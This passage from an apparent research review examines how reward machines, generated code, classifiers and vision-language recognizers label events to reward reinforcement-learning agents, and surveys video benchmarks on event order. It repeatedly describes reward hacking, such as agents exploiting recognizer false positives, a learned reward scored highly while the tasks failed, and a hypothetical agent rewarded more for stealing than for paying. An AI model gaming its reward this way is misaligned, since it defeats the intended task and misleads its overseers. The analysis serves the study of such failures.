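Without a detailed prior, keeping a belief did slightly worse than keeping none on three of the tasks and equally well on the fourth. Performance improved with the detailed prior, which includes facts such as that a locked window can't open. To use those facts, the researchers gave the machine extra states, such as "window unlocked", that the other two versions lacked. The rise from 0.16 to 0.53 therefore reflects the combined effect of the belief, the prior and a more detailed machine. With all three, the reliable labels for the locks could make up for some of the unreliable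 ones for the window.

Opening the window works as well with the recognizer as with true labels, which is still surprising given how poor the recognizer's answers were. One reason may be that the recordings already contained the right behaviour, since an agent that only copied them succeeded 60% of the time. Another is that the answers were better than random. The true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by about 0.10, and even a small difference in the right direction can add up over a million recorded steps. In the pharmacy, that difference would be right at the point where stealing becomes worthwhile.

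The learning algorithm also matters. The 0.53 comes from Implicit Q-Learning, while Flow Q-Learning reached 0.92 on closing and locking with the same recognizer-based reward. Much of the apparent harm from bad labels therefore depended on how the agent learned from them. But Flow Q-Learning did worse on the two tasks with the cube, at 0.61 and 0.47, so it isn't the better choice for every task.

To control the error rate exactly, the researchers took true labels on GeoGrid and flipped each one at random with a fixed probability. These are the results for visiting all six objects in colour order:

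| Labels flipped | Episodes where the machine's state went wrong, without a belief | Success, no belief | Success, belief without a detailed prior | Success, full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Without a belief, a recognizer that was right 98% of the time lost track of the task in nearly half of the episodes. The full belief recovered much of the loss. On the task with forbidden triangles, it raised success from 0.70 to 0.85 at the same error rate. However, these errors were random, as the update assumes, and a real recognizer's consistent mistakes would be harder to handle.

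### What people still supplied

Parac and Ardon tested the language model's propositions and machines, but did not train any agents with them. The agents in the tables above all used propositions, machines and priors written by experts. In the test, the language model wrote propositions and a machine ten times for each of the twelve tasks. In 114 of the 120 attempts, its machine accepted the same sequences as the expert's, and the other six machines were malformed. When given the expert's propositions, it wrote an equivalent machine every time. It also reproduced the expert's prior in 119 of 120 attempts.

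These are good results, and the agents would probably have learned about as well from the generated machines. However, the prompts included a lot of help, such as instructions on how to handle steps that can be undone and when to give a step its own state. The MiniWorld prompts included advice to add a failure for every pickup out of order, because pickups can't be reversed. The commands were also precise, as in "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle." The simple sentences that crowd workers wrote for Quixote have a similar form, but most stories do not.

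People supplied several other things:

| Part | What people provided |
|---|---|
| Scene description | How to read the picture, for example that a red button means a lock is on |
| Physical constraints | What can follow what, for example that the drawer must be open before the cube can go in |
| Questions | The wording for each proposition, for example that a partly open window does not count as open |
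| Reference frames | For each proposition in GeoGrid and the robot's world, one picture where it holds and one where it doesn't |
| Pickup times | The rule that matches a disappearance to the nearest "pick up" action |
| Error rates | True labels for a set of recorded trajectories |
| Recordings | For GeoGrid and MiniWorld, episodes by a program that already headed for the right objects most of the time |

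Some of these entries contain part of the mapping. For example, the robot's scene description includes the rule that if the cube isn't visible, it is in the drawer. This rule probably contributes to the model's 99.3% accuracy on that proposition. It connects what the picture shows to what counts as an event, and a person wrote it, in English instead of code. English is easier to write, and one sentence can cover every camera frame, but the rule is true only in this world, where an unseen cube can't be anywhere else.

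The error rates are a more serious requirement because measuring them takes true labels. The simulator supplied these, but without a simulator, a person would have to watch the recordings and mark each event. The paper describes the set of labelled trajectories as small, but finding even a few examples of a rare event means watching a lot of recordings. If someone finds 20 real payments and the recognizer reports 18 of them, the estimated true positive rate is 90%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

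The error-rate estimates need not be exact. In the test with flipped labels, assuming half the real error rate did no harm. Assuming double the real rate reduced performance by only 0.02 when 2% of the labels were wrong, but when 5% were wrong, it made the belief so uncertain that the agent learned nothing. It seems safer to underestimate the recognizer's error rate somewhat than to overestimate it by a lot, at least on GeoGrid.

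The researchers also kept the version of each agent that did best in trial runs during training. For the robot, this could take up to 2,500 trial episodes per agent. A simulator can automatically determine which episodes succeeded, but with a real robot or a real shop, another recognizer or a person would have to judge each one.

A new task may repeat only part of this work. A different command over the same propositions needs only a new machine. A new proposition needs a question, usually two reference frames, and measured error rates. A new world needs everything in the table. Compared with writing code for each event, this approach saves the most work when many stories share a world and a vocabulary of events.

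### Labelling by generated code

A language model can also write the labelling function as a program. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a reward machine, Python code for each of its events, and a short instruction for each of its states. A second copy of the model criticized the result over several rounds, and a person could intervene.

In Craftium, a 3D game similar to Minecraft, an agent with the generated machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then to mine a diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress. The generated machines also let agents solve three difficult grid puzzles with keys and doors on which none of the other methods learned anything.

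According to Parac and Ardon, the generated code relies on the environment's source code. Where that is available, code has advantages over a recognizer. A program can check that the price of the tablets left the woman's purse as they entered her bag, so it would not confuse buying with stealing. A person can also read the program and find its mistakes before training starts.

Creus Castanver and colleagues report that people had to help in some tasks. In one puzzle, the generated machine had no rule for an agent that picks up a key and then drops it. In another, it gave too few rewards along the way, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors. In all the robot tasks, the labelling code was correct, but agents still got stuck at an early step, for example holding an object without moving it to its place, until a person rescaled the rewards.

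Nobody intervened in another 1,000 puzzles, but a language model judged whether the generated machines and code were correct, so those results are less certain. The researchers also mention that queries to other models could replace the code. RM-VLM does this with pictures.

### Labelling by a trained classifier

A third way is to learn the labelling function from examples. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on recorded episodes in which every state was labelled with the propositions true in it. Agents then learned new tasks from rewards that this classifier and a reward machine produced. The training labels came from a hand-written labelling function, though the researchers note that human annotators could have supplied them.

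A new task needed no new labels as long as it used the same propositions. In the recordings for a simulated robot, no episode involved more than one of three boxes, yet the agent learned to pick up all three in order. It also learned to open a closed drawer and lift the green box out in 61% of attempts. For a story agent, someone could label "waits", "pays" and "leaves" once and reuse those labels in any story about that shop, but a story in which the woman asks for advice would need more labelling.

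Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict the reward for each whole task directly from the same recordings. In the robot's world, agents scored highly according to this model but close to zero according to the true labels. This is a clear case of reward hacking with a learned reward, and it supports recognizing single events and using a machine to track their sequence. The researchers found the problem only because they had the true labels to check against.

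GeoGrid, which comes from this work, allows a direct comparison with RM-VLM. Parac and Ardon trained agents there by live interaction, some with a classifier trained on true labels and others with one trained to imitate the vision-language model. Both groups did equally well on all four tasks, so in this world the vision-language model fully replaced the annotated examples. But the classifier that imitated the model made almost no mistakes in GeoGrid, so agents had few errors to exploit. Parac and Ardon did not run the same live test in the robot's world, where the imitating classifier reported an open drawer in about a quarter of the frames that showed a closed one.

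## Demo2Reward: the wording of the question and the threshold for yes

Parac and Ardon's model answered badly when they asked whether the window was fully open, and they did not try another wording. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) set out to improve the wording. Their method, Demo2Reward, has one vision-language model rewrite the instruction that another model uses to judge success, and uses a few labelled recordings to choose which version to keep. The tasks are single commands to a robot, with no plot, so the results concern how well a recognizer can report one event.

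### Rising reward without success

In Assemble-Nut, a simulated robot arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The researchers gave this instruction to Qwen3-VL-8B, the small open model RoboReward started from, and asked after every step whether the robot had finished. The answer, 1 or 0, was the agent's reward. The reward rose during training, but the agent never got the nut onto the peg.

The model's errors on recordings of correct assembly explain this fairly well. It reported success at 5.3% of the moments before the nut was in place, such as when the arm had only picked it up. It recognized only 0.6% of real successes, too few to make that false positive rate tolerable. TPR − FPR was therefore about −0.05, and an agent that held the nut in the air could expect more reward than one that finished the job. In Rad and colleagues' formula, bad answers come to dominate when this difference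 is negative.

Asking the model at every step makes reward hacking easier, because an agent that finds a position the model wrongly accepts can stay there and collect the reward repeatedly. Gumbsch and colleagues asked only at the end of each episode in all their other experiments, because asking at every step would be too slow on a real robot.

### How the rewriting works

Demo2Reward starts with three recordings of the task done correctly, or ten for the real robot. Someone labels each step by whether the task is finished at that point. A finished task usually stays finished, so the labeller mostly just marks one moment per recording. The software then cuts each recording into prefixes: the first step, the first two steps, and so on up to the whole recording. Each prefix gets the label of its last step. Three recordings of 115 steps each would give 345 clips, although neighbouring clips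 look almost the same.

The model that judges success receives five frames from a clip and the current instruction. A second model, called the meta-critic, receives that instruction, its error rates, one complete labelled recording and five clips that the first model got wrong, then writes a new instruction. If the new instruction scores better on the clips, it replaces the old one. The whole process runs 100 times, and neither model's weights change.

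The score for an instruction *p* is

score(*p*) = TNR(*p*) + 0.01 · TPR(*p*)

where TNR, the true negative rate, is one minus the false positive rate. The researchers chose the small weight because they consider false positives the more serious error. But an instruction that makes the model answer "no" to everything has a TNR of 1 and a TPR of 0, so it scores 1.00. An instruction that detects every success and wrongly accepts 2% of the unfinished clips scores only 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. In general, an instruction beats a constant "no" only if

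TPR / FPR > 100

Few rewrites meet this condition, so a search that reaches a constant "no" rarely escapes it. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the search ten times per task, with two sizes of meta-critic, and kept the best result. For the MetaWorld tasks, which include Assemble-Nut, the ten runs take a total of 20 to 25 hours on a graphics processor, while training the agent takes an hour and a half. The runs can be done in parallel and don't have to be repeated during training.

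### What the new wording gained and lost

In PickPlace-Can, a robot has to move a can from a bin into the right one of four containers. With the plain instruction, the model recognized every success in the recordings but also accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips. If 5% of an agent's episodes succeed early in training and the same rates apply, then out of 1,000 episodes, all 50 successes and about 248 of the 950 failures receive the reward. Only 50 of the 298 rewards, or 17%, go to successful episodes.

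This makes the small weight on true positives easier to defend. An instruction needs a TPR at least 100 times its FPR to beat a constant "no". At the same 5% success rate, at least 84% of the rewards from such an instruction would be deserved, provided its error rates don't get worse during training.

Gumbsch and colleagues report the rates before and after rewriting for four tasks:

| Task | TPR before | FPR before | TPR after | FPR after |
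|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace-Can | 100% | 26.1% | 68.8% | 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% |

In Stick-Pull, a task in which the robot pulls a box with a stick, the answer was always "no" at the start, which the researchers wanted to avoid. In at least one of the ten runs, the answer stopped being always "no".

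The new wording for PickPlace-Can has a slightly worse TPR − FPR than the old one (0.69 against 0.74), but agents learned better from it. This is probably because the old wording's false positives were concentrated in a few situations, such as just after the robot had picked up the can. For an agent that picks up the can and stops there, the old wording's false positive rate may be close to 100%, so finishing the task would earn almost no extra reward. Learning depends on the false positive rate for shortcuts the agent can take, which can be much higher than the average over all unfinished moments.

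Agents also did better with the new wording in NutAssembly-Square, despite a true positive rate of 6.7%, which looks too low to learn from. The new instruction requires the gripper to have let go of the nut. If a recording stops soon after the nut is in place, few of the finished clips may meet that condition, whereas an agent has until the end of the episode to let go. Missing a success also does little harm when a failure gives zero reward and extra steps carry no penalty.

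The pharmacy has a stricter requirement, since buying earns the agent more than stealing there only if TPR − FPR exceeds 0.1. If a recognizer reported 6.7% of purchases and never mistook a theft for a purchase, the agent would still do better by stealing. Raising the reward for buying from 10 to 100 would fix this because the recognizer makes no false reports. If it made even a few, concentrated on theft, a larger reward might not help.

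### Zero errors on three recordings

All the selected instructions had a false positive rate of zero on the recordings, but their true rates may be higher. Zero false positives on 300 independent clips of unfinished tasks would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1%. That confidence is not justified here, because the clips come from only three recordings and the search chose the instruction for doing well on them.

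Even a low false positive rate would matter. If the new wording for PickPlace-Can had a rate of 1% in training, and 5% of episodes succeeded, about 78% of the rewards would be correct. At a false positive rate of 5%, 42% would be correct.

The recordings also leave out most ways of failing. Every unfinished clip shows a robot on its way to success, so the search never tests whether an instruction rejects a dropped can or a can in the wrong container. The plain instruction for PickPlace-Can specifies the can's "corresponding container", while the new instruction accepts any compartment. Leaving out that condition did not lower the score because the recordings show the task done correctly. Agents still did fairly well on this task by the true measure, perhaps because they also learned from demonstrations with the right container.

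Something similar could easily happen in the pharmacy. Three recordings of a woman who waits, pays and leaves contain no theft, so an instruction such as "the box is in her hand and she is facing the door" could get a perfect score even though it would also fit a woman stealing the box. Gumbsch and colleagues mention a related risk, that the wording may fit the recordings too closely and fail if the visual conditions change. They suggest recording from several cameras or keeping the new wording close to the original. More cameras would help with a change of viewpoint, but they would not add an example of theft.

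### What the agents learned

The main experiments used Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning (IBRL). IBRL first trains one policy to copy the demonstrations, then trains a second by trial and error. At each step, each policy suggests an action, and the agent takes the one it estimates will lead to more reward. The demonstrations therefore guided the agent along with the recognizer's reward.

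On four MetaWorld tasks, agents trained with true rewards reached a peak success rate of about 60% to 80%. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% over the plain instruction and nearly matched the results of the true reward on Coffee-Push, in which the robot pushes a mug under a coffee machine. It also did better than the plain instruction on PickPlace-Can and NutAssembly-Square. With a second learning algorithm, tested on two tasks, it did at least as well as the plain instruction.

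The other recognizers did worse:

- **Generative Value Learning**, which Parac and Ardon also used for comparison, solved some of the MetaWorld tasks some of the time.
- **RoboCLIP**, which compares a video of the agent with a video of a demonstration, did not reach a meaningful success rate. Its raw scores for different successful videos of the same task differed by a factor of up to 1,000, so the researchers had to rescale them for each task.
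- **RoboReward** did not either. The researchers tried its five-level score in its original form, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and as a yes-or-no reward with 4 and 5 counted as success. None of these worked consistently on the two tasks they tested.

RoboReward's failure is surprising, since Lee and colleagues had used it to train a real robot successfully. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that its training on recordings of real robots carries over poorly to these simulated scenes. The failure weakens the case for training one recognizer and using it everywhere, although the comparison covered only one simulator, MetaWorld.

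The researchers also tried showing the plain recognizer the whole video or only the last frame, asking it to explain its answer, adding an example video, and using a model four times as large. The larger model was no better or even worse, and the other changes made the agents less successful. Rocamonde and colleagues, by contrast, had found that only their largest model could teach a robot to kneel, so size helps in some cases but not all. Demo2Reward's larger model is still modest at 32 billion parameters, and a much stronger one might need less help with wording.

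The experiments don't include a careful instruction written by a person after watching the plain one fail, so they show that rewording helps, but not that a model does it better than a person would.

In a test on a real robot, an arm already holding a lid had to move it onto a pot. After about 100 episodes, the agent trained with Demo2Reward had a success rate 20% higher than the agent with the plain instruction, and about the same as an agent with a hand-written reward. Each kind of agent was trained three times. The hand-written reward checked whether the gripper was within a few centimetres of a target position, much like the rule that paying happens on square (4, 7). It needed six numbers, whereas the recognizer needed ten labelled recordings and a search lasting hours, so the hand-written rule clearly took less work for this task. However, the rule would stop working if someone moved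 the pot, while the recognizer might still work.

### Reading the new instructions

The rewritten instructions are in ordinary English, so a person can check them. Some are sensible. The one for PickPlace-Can requires the gripper to have released the can, which excludes the false success at pick-up. Others have drifted a long way from the task:

| Task | Plain instruction | What a rewritten instruction requires |
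|---|---|---|
| Coffee-Push | Push a mug under a coffee machine | The mug is fully under the machine, and a small green dot is visible near the spout |
| Stick-Pull | Grasp a stick and pull a box with it | The gripper holds a red stick that touches the box, and the box is close to a green ball |
| Box-Close, third version | Grasp the cover and close the box with it | The gripper has lifted the box off the table, and a green dot is visible on top |

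The green dot and ball are probably the simulator's own marks for the goal position. If so, the instruction works partly because the goal is already marked in the image, and a real coffee machine has no such mark.

The stick in Stick-Pull is blue. The researchers think that the gripper's alignment with the stick affects how the model interprets the picture, and that "red stick" therefore matches the model's perception better than the correct colour. This is possible, but they did not test the same instruction with "blue" in place of "red". The search changes many words at once and keeps or rejects the whole instruction, so a wrong word can survive because the rest is good.

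The third version for Box-Close does not mention a cover or closing anything. Another version requires both a closed box and a gap beneath it, and the version used in the main experiments requires neither the gap nor the dot. Agents trained with the three versions reached similar success rates. Quite different descriptions seem able to separate finished from unfinished clips in the same few recordings, and the search probably does little to favor the one that describes the event.

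The instruction for the real robot is also odd because it rejects any picture in which the gripper still touches the lid, yet the gripper was probably still holding the lid when the task counted as done. The hand-written check looked only at the gripper's position, and the robot's actions were changes of position. If so, the instruction, taken literally, would have rejected every success. The agent learned well anyway, which suggests that the model did not follow it literally.

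This matters for an agent meant to learn from a story, because the story's author may write "she pays the pharmacist" when the recognizer might work best with "the white box is on the left and the drawer is open". The story's sentence could still name the event in the reward machine, but the text used to decide whether the event has happened would describe something else. A reader could notice that the new text doesn't mention money and correct it. It would be harder to tell whether a strange phrase like "red stick" helps, and replacing it with the correct words might make the recognizer worse.

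The rewriting also favours conditions that a single picture can show. Because the model receives only five frames, the researchers told the meta-critic to define success by clear visual evidence and to avoid conditions that depend on seeing every moment of a movement. Many of the resulting instructions mention only the last frame or tell the model to ignore movement. This works for checking whether a can is in a container, but the last frame of a payment may show only a customer and a closed till.

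### Demonstrations instead of a prompt writer

Gumbsch and colleagues reject detailed handwritten prompts because writing them "reintroduces the original reward-specification bottleneck". They are referring to systems whose designers supplied explicit game rules, many examples or explanations of what each game character looks like. Parac and Ardon's scene descriptions and reference frames are similar inputs. If every new task needs a prompt from an expert who knows the scene and the model's weaknesses, that expert has little reason not to write code instead.

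Demo2Reward does reduce this work, because nobody has to know why the model accepts a can in mid-air or think of a phrase that stops it. It also uses only three recordings, while methods that learn a reward purely from demonstrations typically need tens or hundreds. In robotics, people often make such recordings anyway to give the agent a starting point.

But the person who labels the moment when a task is finished now specifies the event, and the search looks for wording that reproduces those labels. Hardly anyone would disagree about when a nut is on a peg, whereas labeling "she pays" requires choosing between the moment the coins leave her hand and the moment the pharmacist accepts them.

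The method also saves less effort for a story agent than for a robot. People use stories partly because stories describe behaviour that nobody has demonstrated in the agent's world. If someone has to act out a trip to the pharmacy three times, the agent could copy those recordings directly. The method makes more sense if the recordings cover single events that many stories reuse, though a new shop with a different counter might need three more recordings.

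### A threshold for "yes"

A simpler way to make a recognizer stricter is to leave the question alone and require more confidence in the answer. *VLAW* (February 2026) did this with its threshold of 0.8 on the probability of "yes". On the 40 hand-labelled attempts, the two methods compare as follows:

| | Direct yes or no | "Yes" above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
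| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |
| Correct judgements | 25 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

The threshold removed six false successes but also five real ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but TPR − FPR rose from 0.24 to 0.34. The sample is small, and with 2 false reports in 18 failures, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

The precision of 83% also depends on the sample, in which more than half of the attempts succeeded. If only 5% had succeeded, precision would have been about 7% with the direct answer and 18% with the threshold, so an agent that rarely succeeds would receive mostly undeserved rewards even with the threshold.

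This was less of a problem in Demo2Reward because the robot already succeeded in 46% of its attempts before training. The recognizer also served as a filter. In each round, a video model simulated 500 attempts per task, and the robot learned only from those that passed and from its real successes. If the filter rejects a good attempt, the video model can generate another. Such an error does more harm to an agent that learns by trial and error, because when the recognizer misses a purchase, buying looks less worthwhile to the agent.

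After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of its attempts, compared with 75.2% for a version that learned only from its real successes. The researchers did not train a robot with the direct answers, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed. Before a threshold could be set, they also had to fine-tune the recognizer on the first round of real attempts, 50 for each of five kinds of task, and record by hand whether each attempt had succeeded.

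Raising the threshold can turn a "yes" into a "no" but never the reverse, so it cannot recover successes that the recognizer misses. In Stick-Pull, where the plain instruction never produced a "yes", a higher threshold would have changed nothing. In Assemble-Nut, it might have removed the false rewards, but it could not have raised the true positive rate above 0.6%. Rewording the question increased the true positive rate in both tasks.

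The two methods could be combined by first searching for the wording and then using the labelled clips to set the probability required for "yes". Both steps would be more useful if the clips also showed wrong ways of doing the task. For the pharmacy, that means recording a few thefts and labelling them "not paid", which would take little time once someone had thought of theft.

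## Tests of whether video models see the order of events or fill in the story

Demo2Reward and VLAW use a recognizer to check for one event at the end of one attempt. A story reward depends on several events happening in a particular order. A video-language model can often guess what happened without using the frames much, because its training data contain many descriptions of people cooking, shopping and lighting fires, nearly always in the usual order. The guess will be right for most videos, so ordinary footage seldom reveals that the model is guessing.

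Several groups have built tests that distinguish whether a video model sees the order of events or fills in the story. None of these tests involves training an agent from a story, so they measure how a recognizer might fail but not how an agent would behave as a result.

### A campfire in the wrong order

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When*, shuffled the frames of videos from existing tests. The open model LLaVA-OneVision kept at least 82% of its original accuracy on each test, so most of the questions evidently did not depend on frame order.

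They then took instructional videos with three to six captioned events and asked three commercial models to put the captions in order. One video shows how to make a campfire:

- A: someone arranges stones in a circle with pine needles in the middle.
- B: someone lights the pine needles.
- C: only burnt ashes remain.

GPT-4o correctly answered A, B, C. The researchers then swapped the first and last parts, so the video began with ashes and ended with the stones. GPT-4o again answered A, B, C.

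On a set of 534 videos, GPT-4o got the whole order right for 40.8% of the original videos and 2.1% of the rearranged ones. Accuracy dropped about as much for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When a model ordered the original video correctly but the rearranged one wrongly, it gave the same answer both times in 78% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and the set of videos. If the wrong answers had been random, this share would have been at most 20%, since a video with three events has five possible wrong orders and videos with more events have more.

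### VECTOR: clips with no usual order

For their main test, VECTOR, Ahn and colleagues joined short clips from Kinetics, a collection of videos that each show one of 700 human actions. They picked the actions at random, so knowing how people normally behave doesn't help predict which comes next. The basic task is to list four or eight actions in order, choosing from 20 candidates.

In a second kind of task, one clip interrupts a repeating pattern, and the model has to name that clip's position. For example, if the clips show swimming, eating spaghetti, swimming, eating ice cream, eating spaghetti, swimming and eating spaghetti, the answer is the fourth. On seven-clip sequences, people were right 80% of the time, GPT-4o 19% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 18%, while guessing would give 14%.

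The researchers scored the listing task in several ways. If the true order is A, B, C, D and the model answers A, C, B, D, it has named all four events but put only three in the right relative order, and the list as a whole counts as wrong.

| | Four events, whole list right | Eight events, whole list right | Eight events, share named | Eight events, share in the right relative order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
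| People | 85.0% | 80.0% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 51.7% | 92.4% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0% | 59.3% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 23.0% | 0.3% | 79.6% | 57.9% |

The last two columns separate two kinds of failure. LLaVA-OneVision named most of the events but put many in the wrong place. GPT-4o put nearly every event it named in the right order, and its lists were wrong mainly because it left out or misidentified an event. If it names each event correctly 92.4% of the time and errors are independent, it should get all eight right in about 53% of videos (0.924⁸), close to the 51.7% it achieved.

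So GPT-4o followed the order of events fairly well when they were unrelated, but lost it when they belonged to a familiar procedure. The comparison isn't exact, because the instructional videos were harder for GPT-4o even in their original form. But stories are much more like a familiar procedure, such as making a campfire, than a random mix of unrelated events. A good score on VECTOR is therefore weak evidence of how well a recognizer will do on a trip to the pharmacy, where the usual order is well known and the agent may not follow it.

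Training helps with part of the problem. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on 120,000 event-by-event descriptions and had it write out what happened before it answered. Its score on four events rose from 23.0% to 41.7%, but it still scored only 4.3% on eight events. Having the model write out the events without fine-tuning hardly changed its score.

### NOAH: one clip that doesn't belong

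VECTOR removes the storyline, while *NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps it but inserts a clip from another video. The researchers took 1,000 videos with at least four annotated events each. For each video, they used CLIP to select three clips from other videos, one most similar to it, one least similar and one of middling similarity. They inserted each clip at the start, in the middle and at the end, one position at a time, which produced nine versions of each video.

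To see how the questions work, suppose someone has inserted a clip of a person washing a dog into a video about changing a tyre, just before the person tightens the bolts. (The content is invented, but the questions follow the researchers' templates.)

- **Existence.** The model must say that the dog-washing occurs, and that an event drawn at random from other videos, such as someone playing the violin, does not.
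- **Order.** The model must say "yes" when asked whether dog-washing is the event before the bolts, and "no" when asked whether it is the next event after them.
- **Narrative.** The model must reject an invented event that would fit the video, perhaps the person drying the dog with a towel.

Questions come in pairs, and the model must answer both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers also had the models describe each video, and a language model compared the descriptions with the annotations. BLIP-3-Video's description of a vacuum cleaner advertisement left out a shot of a noise meter.

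| Model | Descriptions with an invented event | Inserted events left out | Existence | Order | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 19% | 69% | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 40% | 70% | 15% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 71% | 34% | 94% | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 67% | 35% | 97% | 60% | 54% |
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 77% | 86% | 29% | 4% | 28% |

The gap between the existence and narrative questions is the most relevant result for a story reward. Qwen2.5-VL 7B almost never accepted a random absent event, but it got only 54% of the pairs right when the absent event fitted the video. For example, if a video shows a woman waiting at a pharmacy counter and leaving with tablets, "she paid" fits even if the payment is never shown. The gap was smaller for the 72B model, and Gemini did about equally badly on both kinds of question.

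Lee and colleagues attribute these errors to the models' preference for a coherent storyline. The table alone can't establish this, since a model may also leave out an event for brevity or because it can't recognize it. The researchers therefore ran a control in which they showed three models eight frames of the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the foreign clip. The share of invented events rose only slightly in all three models, for example from 48.3% to 52.3% in Video-LLaVA. The share of original events left out fell in two of them.

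The control for missed events is flawed because a model received eight frames of the foreign clip when the clip was shown alone, but only one in the combined video. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the existence questions fell from 93.7% to 83.0%, and some of that drop must come from having fewer frames. LLaVA-OneVision also missed the foreign clip more often when it resembled the rest of the video, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the model suppressed whatever did not fit the story. It may have merged two similar scenes into one.

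NOAH is good evidence that models accept plausible events that did not happen. It is weaker evidence about why real events go missing.

### Picture stories and filtered videos

TempVS is the test closest to actual stories. In *Burn After Reading*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on its 2,085 picture sequences from cartoons, films and photo albums. In one task, the model must judge whether a statement such as "Fred drove home before Wilma spoke to someone" is true. In a separate grounding test, it must identify which picture shows each event, so the researchers could tell whether a model had failed to recognize the events or to order them.

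People judged 82.5% of the statements about two events correctly. The best model, the 26-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, reached 60.3%, and guessing would give 50%. Its score rose to just 62.1% when the researchers counted only the cases in which it had matched both events to the right pictures, so recognizing the events was evidently not enough to judge the statements correctly.

The five best models also answered "true" too often. The bias was worst when the statement just placed two sentences one after the other, as most stories do. The models then accepted 72.9% of the true statements and 65.6% of the false ones. If a recognizer with those rates judged "She waits in line. She pays." as a whole, TPR − FPR would be 0.07, less than the 0.1 needed to make buying worthwhile in the pharmacy. When the statement contained the word "before", the difference was about 0.28.

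Models did much better at arranging sentences to fit a series of pictures than at arranging pictures to fit a text. The largest InternVL2.5 model scored 86.3% at ordering sentences with full captions, where people scored 89.3%. Its best score at ordering pictures was 53.8%, against 77.9% for people.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. In the spring of 2026, Chen, Meng and colleagues (*TOC-Bench*, 2026) tested newer ones with questions about what happens to particular objects in real videos. They generated 45,527 questions and removed those that a model could answer from the text alone, from a single frame or from shuffled frames. After this filtering and a human check, 2,323 questions remained. The videos average about 29 seconds, and most models received 32 frames of each.

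| Question | People | GPT-5.5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | 94.5% | 68.9% | 50.0% |
| Which of two objects' events came first? | 87.2% | 63.1% | 50.0% |
| Put several events in order | 80.0% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| How many times did it happen? | 84.0% | 18.3% | 25.0% |
| Questions about an object or event that isn't there | 89.5% | 42.8% | 25.0% |
| All questions | 89.3% | 47.1% | 30.4% |

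GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score of the 23 models, but it did worse than guessing on counting. Grok 4.3 did best on questions about absent objects and events, with 53.8%.

These figures overstate how often a model would be wrong on ordinary footage, because the filter kept the questions that models can't answer with shortcuts. People also saw the whole video, while the models saw about one frame per second. Even so, reward hacking could lead an agent to the kinds of cases the filter kept.

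### When the frames don't settle the order

A model that sees only sampled frames sometimes cannot tell the order of events. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such cases. In one recording, someone opens a notebook and turns on a lamp. Four frames show the notebook closed and the lamp off at the start, then the notebook open and the lamp on at the end. The frames show that both actions happened but not which came first, so the correct answer is "unclear". Adding the two frames from the middle shows that the notebook was opened first, while adding two more from near the start and end still leaves the order unclear.

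Given the four frames, Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the lamp came first. A thinking version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, correctly answered "unclear".

The benchmark has 579 recordings with four sets of frames each. The model is told in the prompt that neither action is guaranteed to occur and that it must not assume an unseen action happened earlier or later. The table's second column gives the share of correct orders, and the last three give the share of correct "unclear" answers.

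| Model | Frames settle the order | Neither action shown | One action shown | Both shown, order open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8% | 98.2% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 95.0% | 91.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0% | 91.0% | 50.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6% | 74.4% | 6.5% | 24.4% |
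| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.9% | 66.6% | 22.7% | 9.9% |

Two annotators independently labelled 128 of the inputs and agreed completely on 125, so the best commercial model is probably close to human performance on this task.

The column for one visible action matters most for stories. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Demo2Reward used as its recognizer, put the two actions in order or gave another wrong answer for about three quarters of these inputs, although one of the actions appeared in no frame. Feng and colleagues also asked six models separately whether each action had occurred. Five of the six still ordered the two actions in at least 69% of the cases where they correctly reported that only one had occurred.

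With thinking, the share fell from 98% to 42% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 69% to 13% for Qwen3.8-27B. Thinking failed more often when the frames began after the first action, with its result already in view. The thinking models then tended to infer that somebody had performed the action during the recording. A pharmacy recording that starts with a box already on the counter could mislead a recognizer in the same way.

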